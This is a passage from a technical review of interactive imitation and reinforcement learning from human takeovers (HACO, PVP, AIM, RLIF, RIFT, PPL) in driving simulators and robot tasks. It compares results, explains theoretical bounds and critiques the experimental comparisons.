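In HACO's main experiment, one person sat at a steering wheel and took over by pressing a paddle. The agent trained on 50 MetaDrive scenes with traffic, cones and other obstacles, and the researchers tested it on 50 others. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 8,300 of them. Over three runs, the agents reached their destination on 83 per cent of test drives.

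A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a hand-designed reward did about as well, succeeding on 82 per cent of drives, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions in training, compared with 30 for HACO. Behaviour cloning on 36,000 steps of human driving succeeded on only 1 per cent.

HACO's agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues explain that the human usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the agent learned to do the same. The cosine cost also makes slow driving more likely, since it is near its maximum when the agent accelerates and the human brakes.

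HAIM-DRL used one driver with seven years' experience, who supplied about 7,800 of 30,000 steps in 65 minutes. Its agents succeeded about as often as HACO's and disturbed the traffic behind them roughly half as much.

For PVP, Peng and colleagues recruited five students in their twenties, all with driving licences and experience of video games. Each practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives or games with every device and environment. The researchers told them to take over when there was danger, when the car broke traffic rules, or when it behaved in a way they would not. A takeover could therefore reflect a driver's taste or a safety concern, and PVP gave both the same labels.

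The next table compares PVP with a new run of HACO on three control devices, after 40,000 steps of training in MetaDrive.

| Device | HACO: human steps | HACO: success | PVP: human steps | PVP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 21,200 | 36% | 10,300 | 81% |
| Keyboard | 19,200 | 14% | 14,600 | 86% |
| Gamepad | 28,400 | 0% | 7,400 | 92% |

Peng and colleagues argue that HACO failed on the gamepad because people tend to push the stick as far as it will go, and HACO's unbounded values reinforce these extreme actions.

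PVP's lead is probably real, but the table may exaggerate it. HACO's success rate with a steering wheel fell from 83 per cent in its own paper to 36 per cent here, although the simulator was the same and the new run was longer. The new run used a learning rate three times as high and 128 recorded steps per update instead of 1,024, and the drivers may also have differed. In a later test with a real person and only 10,000 steps, Cai and colleagues measured success rates of 46 per cent for PVP and 11 per cent for HACO.

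Training PVP with the gamepad took about an hour. In CARLA it took less than 30 minutes, with 6,600 human steps out of 24,000. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP learned the driving task in 16 minutes from 1,200 human steps. These results come from the best version of the policy saved during each run, which somewhat overstates the performance of every method.

Several parts of PVP contributed to its success:

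- **Spreading values.** Without the TD loss, success in MetaDrive fell from 86 to 22 per cent.
- **Balanced sampling.** PVP draws half of each training batch from human driving and half from the agent's. Before this change, the agent sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, because that lesson filled only a few steps of the log. Without balanced sampling, success in CARLA fell from 73 to 33 per cent.
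- **Predictable actions.** PVP's agent always picks the same action in the same state. A version with random variation succeeded on 20 per cent of CARLA drives and needed almost twice as much human driving. The drivers said that the car swerved about and was hard to correct.

The drivers also rated the methods from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less stress. PVP scored 4.7 on stress and HACO 2.3. PVP scored 4.8 and HACO 3.0 on how well the agent complied with the drivers' intentions. Only five drivers gave ratings, but their complaints about erratic steering are consistent with the ablation.

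Peng and colleagues also prove that the average rate of undesired actions per step during training is at most κ + εψ. Here κ is the rate at which the human lets a bad action through, ε is the human's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. If κ is 0.1 per cent, ε is 1 per cent and ψ is 37 per cent, the limit is 0.47 per cent, or 188 undesired actions in 40,000 steps. This limit depends on an attentive supervisor and doesn't apply once the agent drives alone.

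### Real robots and an agent that asks for help

PVP and HACO are now mainly baselines for newer methods. Both were originally tested only in simulation. A later paper from the same group, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), trained a real four-legged robot and a real wheeled delivery robot with PVP4Real, which keeps PVP's critic and adds a behaviour cloning loss for the policy.

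Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images, and both robots learned to follow a person. The researchers compared PVP4Real with behaviour cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and ran 20 trials for each test.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
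|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: follow a person who stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |

The sharp turn never occurred in training. Peng and colleagues explain that the person was rarely out of view in the cloned policy's demonstrations, so the policy had not learned to find them again, whereas the takeovers had covered such moments. The results show that learning from takeovers can work on real robots with noisy cameras. They don't show how much the value labels contributed, because cloning was the only other method tested on the robots. Copying the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, might have given much of the same advantage. The simulated experiments included PVP,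 which reached similar results with more takeovers, but a program acted as the supervisor there.

The second gap was that PVP needs a person to pay attention throughout training, even when the agent drives well. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, let the agent ask for help. Their method, AIM, uses a supervisor's takeovers during the first two drives to train a critic that predicts when the supervisor would step in.

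AIM reverses PVP's labels, so a high value means that a takeover is likely. Human actions get −1, and the agent's actions get +1 only where they differ from the human's by more than a set amount. This avoids the conflicting labels that PVP assigns when the two actions agree. A TD loss spreads the values to earlier states, so the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. It does so when its action's value is in the top 5 per cent for recorded states, and takes control back once its proposed actions are close enough to the expert's. AIM uses the critic only to decide who drives, and trains the policy to imitate the expert.

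In MetaDrive, AIM succeeded on 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 62 per cent for PVP and 84 per cent for the expert, a trained neural network. Each method was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every PVP step counted towards this limit because PVP needs constant supervision, though the expert acted in only about 400 of them. For AIM, only the steps after a request counted, so the agent drove 7,700 steps and received about 1,900 expert actions. The comparison is fair if attention is the scarce resource, but AIM also had far more data.

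AIM's agent drove most of those steps unsupervised. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the agent would have to detect every danger early enough to request help. Cai and colleagues tested AIM only with programs as experts, which respond to a request immediately. A person who has stopped watching would first have to work out what is happening.

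## RLIF and RIFT: treating a takeover as a penalty

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) applies a penalty of −1 to the step just before a takeover. Unlike HACO and PVP, it does not assume that the human's action deserves a high value.

If the supervisor in the parked-car scene always braked hard at the last second, HG-DAgger would teach the car to do the same. An RLIF agent could instead learn to move over early, although nobody showed it how, and so might drive better than its supervisor.

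The replay buffer holds the agent's own steps, the supervisor's steps and any earlier recordings. The reinforcement learning algorithm must therefore be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an existing algorithm that trains several critics together and mixes old data with new experience, and change only the reward labels.

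### A poor driver with good judgement

RLIF needs a supervisor who steps in more often when the agent acts badly, and Luo and colleagues model such a supervisor with two separate skills. One is a policy for acting, which produces a_h. The other is a value function for judging, Q_ref. The probability of a takeover is

- β, if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a_n) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The tolerance δ sets how much worse than the human's action the agent's action must look before the supervisor objects. When the gap is larger than δ, the supervisor takes over with probability β, which is close to 1, for example 0.95. Suppose δ is 1, and the supervisor values the human's action, "left", at 8 and the agent's action, "straight", at 5. The chance of a takeover is then 95 per cent. If "straight" were worth 7.5, the chance would be 5 per cent. The supervisor's value function, Q_ref, can be much better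 than the supervisor's own policy, since mistakes are often easier to spot than to correct.

The theoretical guarantee concerns a policy that has fully succeeded in avoiding takeovers. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy on the real task, V_exp the value of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement. The learned policy falls short of V* by at most

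min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the share of steps on which the learned policy differs from the supervisor's policy or from the reference policy, whichever is larger. Suppose V* is 100, V_ref is 95, V_exp is 80, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.4 and γ is 0.99. The first term is 5 and the second is 20, so the learned policy is worth at least 75. In the corresponding bound for DAgger, the first term is V* − V_exp, or 20, so the learned policy is only guaranteed to be worth at least 60 if ε is the same.

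Luo and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. The results for both methods are worst-case bounds, and the DAgger proof analyses a policy that maximises the takeover reward rather than one that copies the human. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor's own behaviour would not trigger takeovers. A policy identical to the supervisor's would then be optimal for RLIF, so the theorem allows the agent to surpass its supervisor but does not guarantee it.

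### RLIF in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tasks were to turn a pen with a 24-joint robot hand and to move a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker forward. Programs of varying skill acted as supervisors, and in the random condition they took over at arbitrary moments. For the hopper and the walker, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and the pen scores are success rates.

| Task and supervisor's level | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
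|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopper, about 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF did about as well on the hopper and walker tasks under a poor supervisor as under an excellent one, whereas HG-DAgger scored lower when the supervisor was less skilled. RLIF did not win every comparison. HG-DAgger scored 113 on the walker task when an excellent supervisor took over at random moments and was in control about 85 per cent of the time.

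However, the poor supervisors were very good at judging when to step in. In the walker test, the program that walked at the 20 per cent level used a value function from the 110 per cent level to make that decision. When Luo and colleagues replaced this with a value function from the 60 per cent level, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with one from the 10 per cent level it fell to 34. The result therefore applies much less to people who misjudge what they see than to people who are clumsy but perceptive.

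The agents also started with expert recordings in the replay buffer, 50 for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker, all with a reward of 0. Behaviour cloning, whose score does not depend on the supervisor, reached 65 on the hopper task. The recordings probably explain why RLIF scored 75 on that task with a poor supervisor and random takeovers, since the timing of those takeovers contained no information about mistakes. RLIF did not learn to hop from the penalty alone, but its comparison with the DAgger methods is fair because they trained on the same recordings.

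In tests on a real robot arm, a person took over by touching a 3D mouse and returned control by letting go. In the first task, the robot used images from two cameras on the arm to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, it reached a 100 per cent success rate within six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets and pauses. In the second task, it hooked a piece of cloth and pulled it open, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

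These results show that the timing of an expert's takeovers can carry enough information for short, precise tasks. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator intervened whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, even if nothing was about to break. An arm hovering safely above the hole would presumably have prompted a takeover too. Later work on MILE and Q-OIL tested a wider range of participants.

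RLIF's performance can decline with longer training. *GAINS* (2026), which proposes a method for handling inconsistent human interventions, compared the original RLIF with a version that also received rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. On a cabinet-opening task, the two performed similarly for the first 3,000 steps. The original then deteriorated rapidly because it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers.

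### Why avoiding takeovers leaves the task open

The 2026 analysis of RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning) examined this weakness for *emergency stops*, in which the supervisor ends the run without demonstrating a correction. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) had used such stops to keep agents from wasting time on hopeless runs, which greatly reduced the experience they needed but slightly lowered their final performance. Those agents also received a task reward, whereas the RIFT analysis examined what an agent learns from the stops alone.

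It describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, d(s, a), which is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in there, the policy's rate of takeovers is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a).

This is a weighted sum, so blending two occupancy measures blends their takeover rates in the same proportion. If two policies both have the lowest possible rate, every blend of their occupancy measures has it too. With a finite number of states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Those with the lowest takeover rate fill one *face*, which may be a single corner, an edge or a larger flat side.

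Suppose that in the parked-car scene the agent has only three possible runs. It can drive around the parked car and finish the route, stop safely behind the car, or keep going until the supervisor stops it just before a crash. The takeover returns are 0, 0 and −1. If the agent chooses among these runs at random, its expected return depends only on the probability of the third, so every mix of finishing and stopping has the same expected return of 0. More data would not help distinguish finishing from stopping, because the signal is the same for both.

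With an *informative* supervisor, any policy with the fewest takeovers is nearly as good as any other. The measure is the largest gap in true task reward between any two policies on the face, and a smaller gap means a more informative supervisor. If finishing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, the gap in the example is 1, so the takeovers give no information about whether the agent will finish. A supervisor who also took over whenever the car stood still for ten seconds would give the second run a return of −1. The face would then shrink to a single corner, and the agent would have to finish the route to avoid takeovers.

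The policy RLIF selects from the face depends on its learning algorithm, RLPD. RLPD builds on soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions. As the weight on this bonus shrinks towards zero, the algorithm first minimises takeovers and then selects the policy on that face with the most varied actions. This is equivalent to *maximum-entropy* learning with zero reward, restricted to the behaviours the supervisor tolerates.

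Under maximum entropy, the agent in the three-run example finishes half the time and stops half the time, assuming equally long runs and no discounting. With nine places to stop and one way to finish, it would finish 10 per cent of the time. The HACO agents that parked at the start when every takeover carried the same penalty avoided penalties in a similar way.

The RIFT paper demonstrates the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently. A simple rule acted as the supervisor and took over when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground. Its behaviour also varied widely between training runs, as one would expect if many different policies satisfy the objective equally well.

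### Supplying the missing goal

The most direct solution is to add a task reward. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a reward of 10 for completing a robot task and −0.05 for every other step. Without discounting, a run that succeeds on its 50th step earns 7.55, while one that waits safely for 50 steps earns −2.5. The paper also argues that plain reinforcement learning makes too little use of good human actions. Its method imitates the human in some states and uses the critic to improve on the human in others.

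*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, keeps the takeover penalty and adds it to a sparse task reward. It spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover and puts the largest share on the last one, because earlier steps are less certain to have caused the problem. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so one with many corrections can still benefit from success at the end.

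Even with a critic, spreading a penalty over too many steps can hurt performance. On the whiteboard task in *ROVE*, success fell from 80 to 65 per cent when the critic's horizon grew from 16 to 50 steps. The longer horizon made the learned values less responsive to whether the robot was recovering at that moment.

A task reward requires a definition of success and a way to detect it, which learning from takeovers was meant to avoid. RIFT instead gets its goal from a *prior policy*, π₀, which the agent had before supervision began. It looks for a policy that leads to few takeovers and stays close to the prior. To do this, it minimizes the expected takeovers plus ω times the *KL divergence* from the prior, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones.

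Expanding the divergence turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

−φ(s, a) + ω · log π₀(a | s),

plus a variety bonus with weight ω. The second term rewards actions that the prior would probably have taken. The prior is itself the best policy for that term and the bonus together, so training can start from the prior and treat the takeover penalty as a correction. This technique is *residual Q-learning*, and it does not require knowing the reward on which anyone trained the prior. *MEReQ* (2024) had already combined residual Q-learning with human interventions, but through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the human's behaviour. RIFT uses the takeover penalty directly.

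In the three-run example, RIFT multiplies the prior probability of each run by exp(−takeovers/ω) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.6 for finishing, 0.1 for stopping and 0.3 for heading for a crash.

| Run | Task reward | Takeover return | Prior | RLIF in the limit | RIFT, ω = 0.5 | RIFT in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the route | 1 | 0 | 60% | 50% | 81% | 86% |
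| Stops safely | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Heads for a crash | 0 | −1 | 30% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

As ω approaches zero, both RIFT and RLIF remove the crash. RIFT keeps the prior's six-to-one ratio of finishing to stopping, but RLIF loses it and finishes less often than the prior did.

Ending a run can act as a hidden penalty. If the critic treats an emergency stop as a true ending, its target leaves out all the reward the agent could have earned afterwards. Suppose the step before the stop has a reward of −1, the next state is worth 5, and the discount is 0.99. The target is then −1 without the next state and −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95 with it. RIFT uses the target that includes the next state. In a RIFT experiment that left out the next state and set the takeover penalty to zero, the agent still learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed.

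### Strong, weak and late supervisors

The tests used Lunar Lander and two simulated walking or running tasks, Bipedal Walker and Half Cheetah. The supervisor judged actions using an optimal policy trained on the true reward, and stepped in whenever the agent's action was worse than the best action by more than a threshold B. This threshold plays the same role as δ in RLIF. In Lunar Lander, B was 1 for the strictest supervisor, 3 for a moderate one and 5 for the most tolerant.

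RIFT did better than RLIF in all three environments. Its lead was largest when the supervisor was tolerant and the prior was good, as the analysis predicts. In Half Cheetah, the RLIF agent bounced up and down while creeping forward, and the RIFT agent ran faster and more efficiently.

The developers then violated their own assumptions by making the supervisor late or unreliable. The table gives success rates measured after training, when no supervisor was present.

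| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at once | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a takeover | 31% | 99% |
| Interrupts 80% of good runs needlessly | 47% | 92% |
| Interrupts 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain, with margins of roughly 15 to 25 points in most rows, but it clearly fails at a delay of 32 steps. A late penalty falls on the wrong steps, and RLIF has no other signal to learn from, whereas RIFT can still use the prior. Missed takeovers only weaken the penalty. Needless stops do more damage, probably because they also prevent the agent from seeing the rest of the run.

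In these tests, RLIF was RIFT with ω set to zero. Emergency stops provide no human actions, so this version lacked the corrections that filled the replay buffer in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The results are strong evidence that the penalty alone is not enough, but they do not show how the full version of RLIF would perform under the same delays.

### What the prior has to contain

RIFT's theory guarantees that the new policy will cause fewer takeovers than the prior, unless the prior already causes as few as possible. It doesn't guarantee better performance on the task. If the prior in the three-run example had stopped 60 per cent of the time and finished 10 per cent, RIFT would finish only 14 per cent of the time. No other rule for choosing a policy could avoid this problem in general, because as long as the face contains at least two different behaviours, there is some task for which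 the rule picks the wrong one.

The prior therefore has to favour useful behaviour over merely safe behaviour. In the experiments, the priors came from cloning an optimal policy's demonstrations, so even the weaker ones contained information about the task. To test whether that information mattered, the developers built a prior by training an agent on the takeover penalty alone. It succeeded on nearly half of its attempts, but RIFT barely changed that rate because the prior contained no information beyond what the takeovers already provided.

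A good prior doesn't fully make up for a supervisor who overlooks a danger either. When the rule in Lunar Lander covered only horizontal movement, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground, which the rule did not penalise.

Still, the agent can learn behavior that the prior lacks. In another Lunar Lander test, the supervisor objected even to some of the expert's descents. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed first landing. The weight ω also needs little tuning, since values spanning one or two orders of magnitude gave nearly the best results.

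The larger obstacle to using RIFT with people may be the amount of supervision it needs. The Lunar Lander agents trained for 2.5 million steps, and only the critic learned during the first 200,000. At the ten steps per second of the robot arm in the peg test, the full training would take about 69 hours, and someone would have to be ready to press the stop button throughout. All of RIFT's supervisors were programs, so the experiments do not show whether it would work with the few hours of attention a person could realistically give.

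## Predictive Preference Learning: applying one takeover to predicted future states

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) needs only a few thousand supervised steps, whereas RIFT's agents trained for millions. Cai and colleagues used PPL to train a driving agent in 12 minutes, and the human supervisor drove for less than a third of the steps.

PPL shows the supervisor where the car is heading, so that they can take over before anything goes wrong. It also applies each correction to predicted states that the car has not reached. This is useful because early takeovers keep the car out of dangerous states, so the data doesn't show how to handle them. A supervisor who steers around a parked car from 20 metres away never shows what to do at 5 metres, but the agent may still get that close when it drives itself.

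### From one takeover to fifty preference pairs

In MetaDrive, PPL runs in cycles of ten steps, or one second:

1. The agent proposes an action, a_n.
2. A predictor repeats that action for ten steps and works out where the car would go. The screen shows the path as dots, in red if it leads to a collision and in green if it is safe.
3. The person decides whether to take over for the next second. If they don't, the agent drives on and picks a new action at each step.
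4. At every step of a takeover, the program records the human's action, a_h, and the action the agent would have taken. It then predicts the first L states the car would reach by repeating the agent's action.
5. The program stores the pair "a_h over a_n" for the current state and again for each of the L predicted states.

L, the *preference horizon*, is 4 for driving, so each step of human control produces five pairs and a one-second takeover produces 50. Ten of those pairs are for states the car visited. The other 40 are for states it would soon reach if the agent regained control at some point on the human's path and repeated its proposed action.

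The policy trains on the sum of a pairwise loss over all the stored pairs, in a form first developed for machine translation, and a behaviour cloning loss over the human's real actions, which keeps the policy from overshooting the correction. The cloning loss covers only states the human drove through. In the predicted states, only the pairwise loss applies, so any protection against overshooting has to generalise from similar states in the human's data.

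The pairwise loss also avoids the conflicting labels that PVP assigns when the agent agrees with the human. If the two actions are identical, their log-probabilities cancel and the pair has no effect on the policy.

Cai and colleagues built two predictors. One runs a copy of the simulator ahead of the real drive. The other is a *kinematic bicycle model*, which represents the car as having one front and one rear wheel and computes its path from its speed and steering. The bicycle model is faster and does not need a simulator, but it treats all other traffic as stationary.

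Both predictors hold one action fixed for a second, although the agent would choose a new action at each step. They may therefore predict that a car driving straight towards a bend will leave the road, even if the agent would have turned in time.

### Where the same correction stops fitting

PPL assumes that the human's correction would also suit each predicted state. Nobody observes what the human would do in those states, because the takeover prevents the car from reaching them.

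Suppose a car travels 1 metre per step, or 36 km/h, and enters a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres. It has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. The agent proposes to go straight, and the forecast shows the car crossing the edge of the lane within a second. The driver takes over and steers left by 0.2, which follows the bend. Further on, the road bends just as sharply to the right. Two metres before the right-hand bend begins, the driver is still steering left by 0.2 and the agent is still proposing to go straight.

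The table shows what happens to the pair "left by 0.2 over straight" when PPL copies it forward from these two moments.

| Moment of the takeover | Predicted state | Position of the car | Suitable action there | Copied pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the left bend | 4 steps ahead | 16 cm right of the lane's centre, pointing 5° outwards | Steer left by more than 0.2 | Correct direction, slightly too gentle |
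| Start of the left bend | 10 steps ahead | 1 m right of the centre, pointing 11° outwards | Steer left hard and brake | Correct direction, much too gentle |
| Just before the right bend | 4 steps ahead | 8 cm right of the centre, parallel to the lane | Steer right | Wrong direction |
| Just before the right bend | 10 steps ahead | 28 cm left of the centre, pointing 7° to the left | Steer right harder | Wrong direction |

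At the start of the bend, copying works fairly well even ten steps ahead. With a pair that prefers a steering angle of 0.2 to 0, the pairwise loss mainly teaches the policy to favour angles above the halfway point of 0.1, which is still useful in a state that calls for 0.3 or 0.5. Cloning the copied action would be worse, because it would teach the policy to steer by exactly 0.2, which is too little in such a state.

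Near the right bend, the copied preference pair is wrong within four steps. A longer horizon adds more wrong pairs, and changing the loss cannot correct a pair that ranks the wrong action higher. The assumption is therefore safest where the road and traffic change little over the horizon.

### The error bound and the best horizon

Cai and colleagues formalise this trade-off with a bound on how far the agent's expected total reward, J(π_n), can fall short of the human's, J(π_h). For a suitably small β,

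J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

The bound contains three errors:

- ε is the optimisation error, the amount by which the agent's policy has a higher pairwise loss than the human's policy would have.
- δ_pref is the label error. It measures the mismatch between the copied pairs and the pairs that the human and the agent would really have produced in the same states.
- δ_dist is the coverage error. It measures the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the agent visits when it drives alone.

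A longer prediction horizon L covers more of the risky states the agent might enter, which should reduce δ_dist. But it also applies each correction to states further from where the human made it, which increases δ_pref. The best L balances these two effects.

The argument that δ_dist falls is about typical training and is not part of the proof. As the agent improves, it visits fewer of the risky states it once headed for, but the old pairs stay in the data. Adding more of those states could then increase the mismatch.

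The full bound shows how much weight the theorem can bear:

J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist].

U is the most that the choice of a single action can change the expected result if the human acts from then on, and γ is the discount factor. M bounds the difference between the log-probabilities of any two actions under either policy. If β is 0.1, as in the experiments, M is 1, ε is 0, and the label and coverage errors are both 0.1, the expression in square brackets is about 1.46. The shortfall can never exceed U/(1 − γ), which corresponds to a value of 1 for that expression, so the bound gives no information. Even with perfect coverage, the bound would be useful only if the label error were below about 0.06.

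The problem is worse in continuous tasks such as driving, where both mismatches compare a finite list of recorded examples with a continuous range of possibilities and so, by the strict definition, are close to their maximum of 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a best horizon exists but can't be used to calculate it.

Cai and colleagues found the best value of L by trial in MetaDrive. Success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The best value, 4, corresponds to 0.4 seconds of driving, much less than the one second shown on the screen.

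### The test with human drivers

Five university students aged 20 to 30 took part, all with driving licences and video game experience. They learned how the screen displayed predicted paths and practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. In the main experiment, each began with one or two drives under full manual control and handed over to the agent when they felt safe.

Cai and colleagues told participants to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted to do. Participants were to put completing the task safely first, and could then guide the agent towards their own driving style. PPL, like PVP, treats all these reasons for intervening the same way.

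The table shows results in MetaDrive with human supervisors and with an automated supervisor that drives using a trained neural network. Every interactive method had 10,000 training steps. In *Thrifty-DAgger* and *Ensemble-DAgger*, the algorithm determines when to request help. *IWR* (Intervention Weighted Regression) imitates the supervisor, with extra weight on corrections. Success is the share of test drives that reached the destination without a supervisor.

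| Method | Steps driven by people | Success, trained by people | Steps driven by the program | Success, trained by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 1,800 | 81% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 2,500 | 56% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 2,900 | 49% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% | 3,200 | 41% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% | 2,700 | 33% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 2,600 | 36% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% | 3,900 | 11% |
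| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% | 20,000 | 12% |
| Supervisor driving alone | – | 95% | – | 83% |

PPL's lead with human supervisors is large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points for PPL and 8 for PVP. PPL's agents covered 90 per cent of the route on average, compared with 71 per cent for PVP's and 40 per cent for EIL's. EIL's agents therefore made some progress on most drives but hardly ever finished.

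Cai and colleagues state on their project page that PPL needs 40 per cent fewer human demonstrations, which matches the comparison with PVP. PPL needed only about 9 per cent less human driving than Thrifty-DAgger, although PPL's agent drove much better.

PPL came within 2 points of the program that trained it but was 19 points behind the human drivers. Results with a programmed supervisor may therefore make the method seem more mature than it is.

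### Separating the display from the loss

Cai and colleagues do not say whether the people who trained the other methods also saw predicted paths. The instructions to participants mention predicted paths without distinguishing between methods, and every interactive baseline used the same ten-step setting, which suggests that all supervisors saw them. But Cai and colleagues also present the display of predicted paths as part of PPL, and write that earlier methods leave the supervisor to anticipate the car's path. If only PPL's supervisors saw the predicted paths, the human comparison cannot show how much of PPL's lead came from the display and how much from the loss function.

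The program provides a fairer comparison because it applied the same takeover rule, based on the predicted path, to every method that learned from takeovers. PPL led PVP by 25 points under this rule, compared with 30 when people supervised. The display therefore probably accounts for only a small part of this lead.

It may matter more for other methods. HACO's success rose from 11 to 36 per cent when the program replaced people as supervisor, while the supervisor's share of the driving fell from 63 to 26 per cent. Taking over sooner, based on forecasts, could explain this, but so could the program's consistency, since it applied the same rule throughout, without fatigue.

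Cai and colleagues also argue that the display reduces the mental effort of supervision. That is plausible, but they did not measure workload, and counting the steps a person drove leaves out the effort of watching the rest. People may also rely on the display too much. A supervisor watching the dots could miss a car pulling out from a side road, because the bicycle model would show that car standing still.

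### What the rejected action adds

The ablations used the program as the supervisor and changed one part of PPL at a time. Neither loss worked well alone. Other versions tested whether the rejected action itself affected the results.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Cloning the human's actions in the states they visited | 42% |
| Cloning the human's actions, copied to predicted states as well | 36% |
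| Full method, but with a random action as the preferred one | 45% |
| Full method, but with a random action as the rejected one | 38% |
| Full method with the real pairs | 81% |

Cai and colleagues give no measure of spread for these figures. In their main comparison with the same supervisor, the standard deviations for interactive methods ranged from 4 to 15 points, so the four versions between 36 and 45 per cent may not differ. The full method is clearly better than all of them.

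This is the best evidence in the driving experiments that the agent's rejected action carries useful information. Copying the human's action into predicted states did not help by itself, which fits the bend example, where the copied action has the right direction but the wrong size. Pairs with a random rejected action did not help either. The policy is often already unlikely to choose a random action, so making it less likely changes little, whereas the agent's own proposal is a mistake the policy is currently making.

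None of these versions removed only the copied pairs and kept the pairs from visited states, so the evidence for copying itself comes mainly from the test of different horizons.

The form of the loss also affected the success rate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a method for training language models, measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy. It succeeded on 80 per cent of drives, but Cai and colleagues first had to clone the reference policy from 10,000 expert steps, more than five times as many as PPL used in total. Two other losses did worse than cloning alone. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two actions, reached 35 per cent, and SLiC-HF, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough, reached 32 per cent.

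These two failures are surprising because both losses limit how far training pushes the actions apart, and pushing them too far is the known weakness of the pairwise loss. Cai and colleagues do not explain the failures, but the settings may have suited one kind of loss better than another. The failures show that turning takeovers into pairs does not guarantee an improvement.

### Noisy forecasts and simulated robot arms

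PPL depends on its predictor both for the display and for the states it adds to the training data. To test this dependence, Cai and colleagues added random noise to the predicted states. In MetaDrive, PPL still did better than all the other methods when the noise was a quarter as large as the state vector. Replacing the simulator with the bicycle model lowered the success rate only from 81 to 78 per cent.

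Random noise is a mild test, however, because its errors have no consistent direction. A real predictor might always underestimate how far a car slides on a wet road, which would shift every predicted state in the same direction.

The predicted states must also have the same form as the policy's input. In MetaDrive, that input is a list of sensor readings, which a simulator can calculate for a position the car never reached. A policy that drives from camera images would need a predicted image for every copied pair.

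Cai and colleagues also tested PPL on two robot tasks in robosuite. In Table Wiping, a simulated arm had to remove randomly placed markings from a whiteboard. In Nut Assembly, it had to pick up a metal ring by its handle and place it over a peg. Neural networks supervised and took over when the expected reward along the predicted path fell below a threshold. The horizon was 4 steps for wiping and 6 for assembly.

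| Method | Table Wiping: supervisor's steps | Table Wiping: success | Nut Assembly: supervisor's steps | Nut Assembly: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 200 | 80% | 48,000 | 51% |
| PVP | 2,300 | 58% | 49,000 | 35% |
| EIL | 2,400 | 53% | 48,000 | 25% |
| IWR | 2,500 | 51% | 54,000 | 29% |
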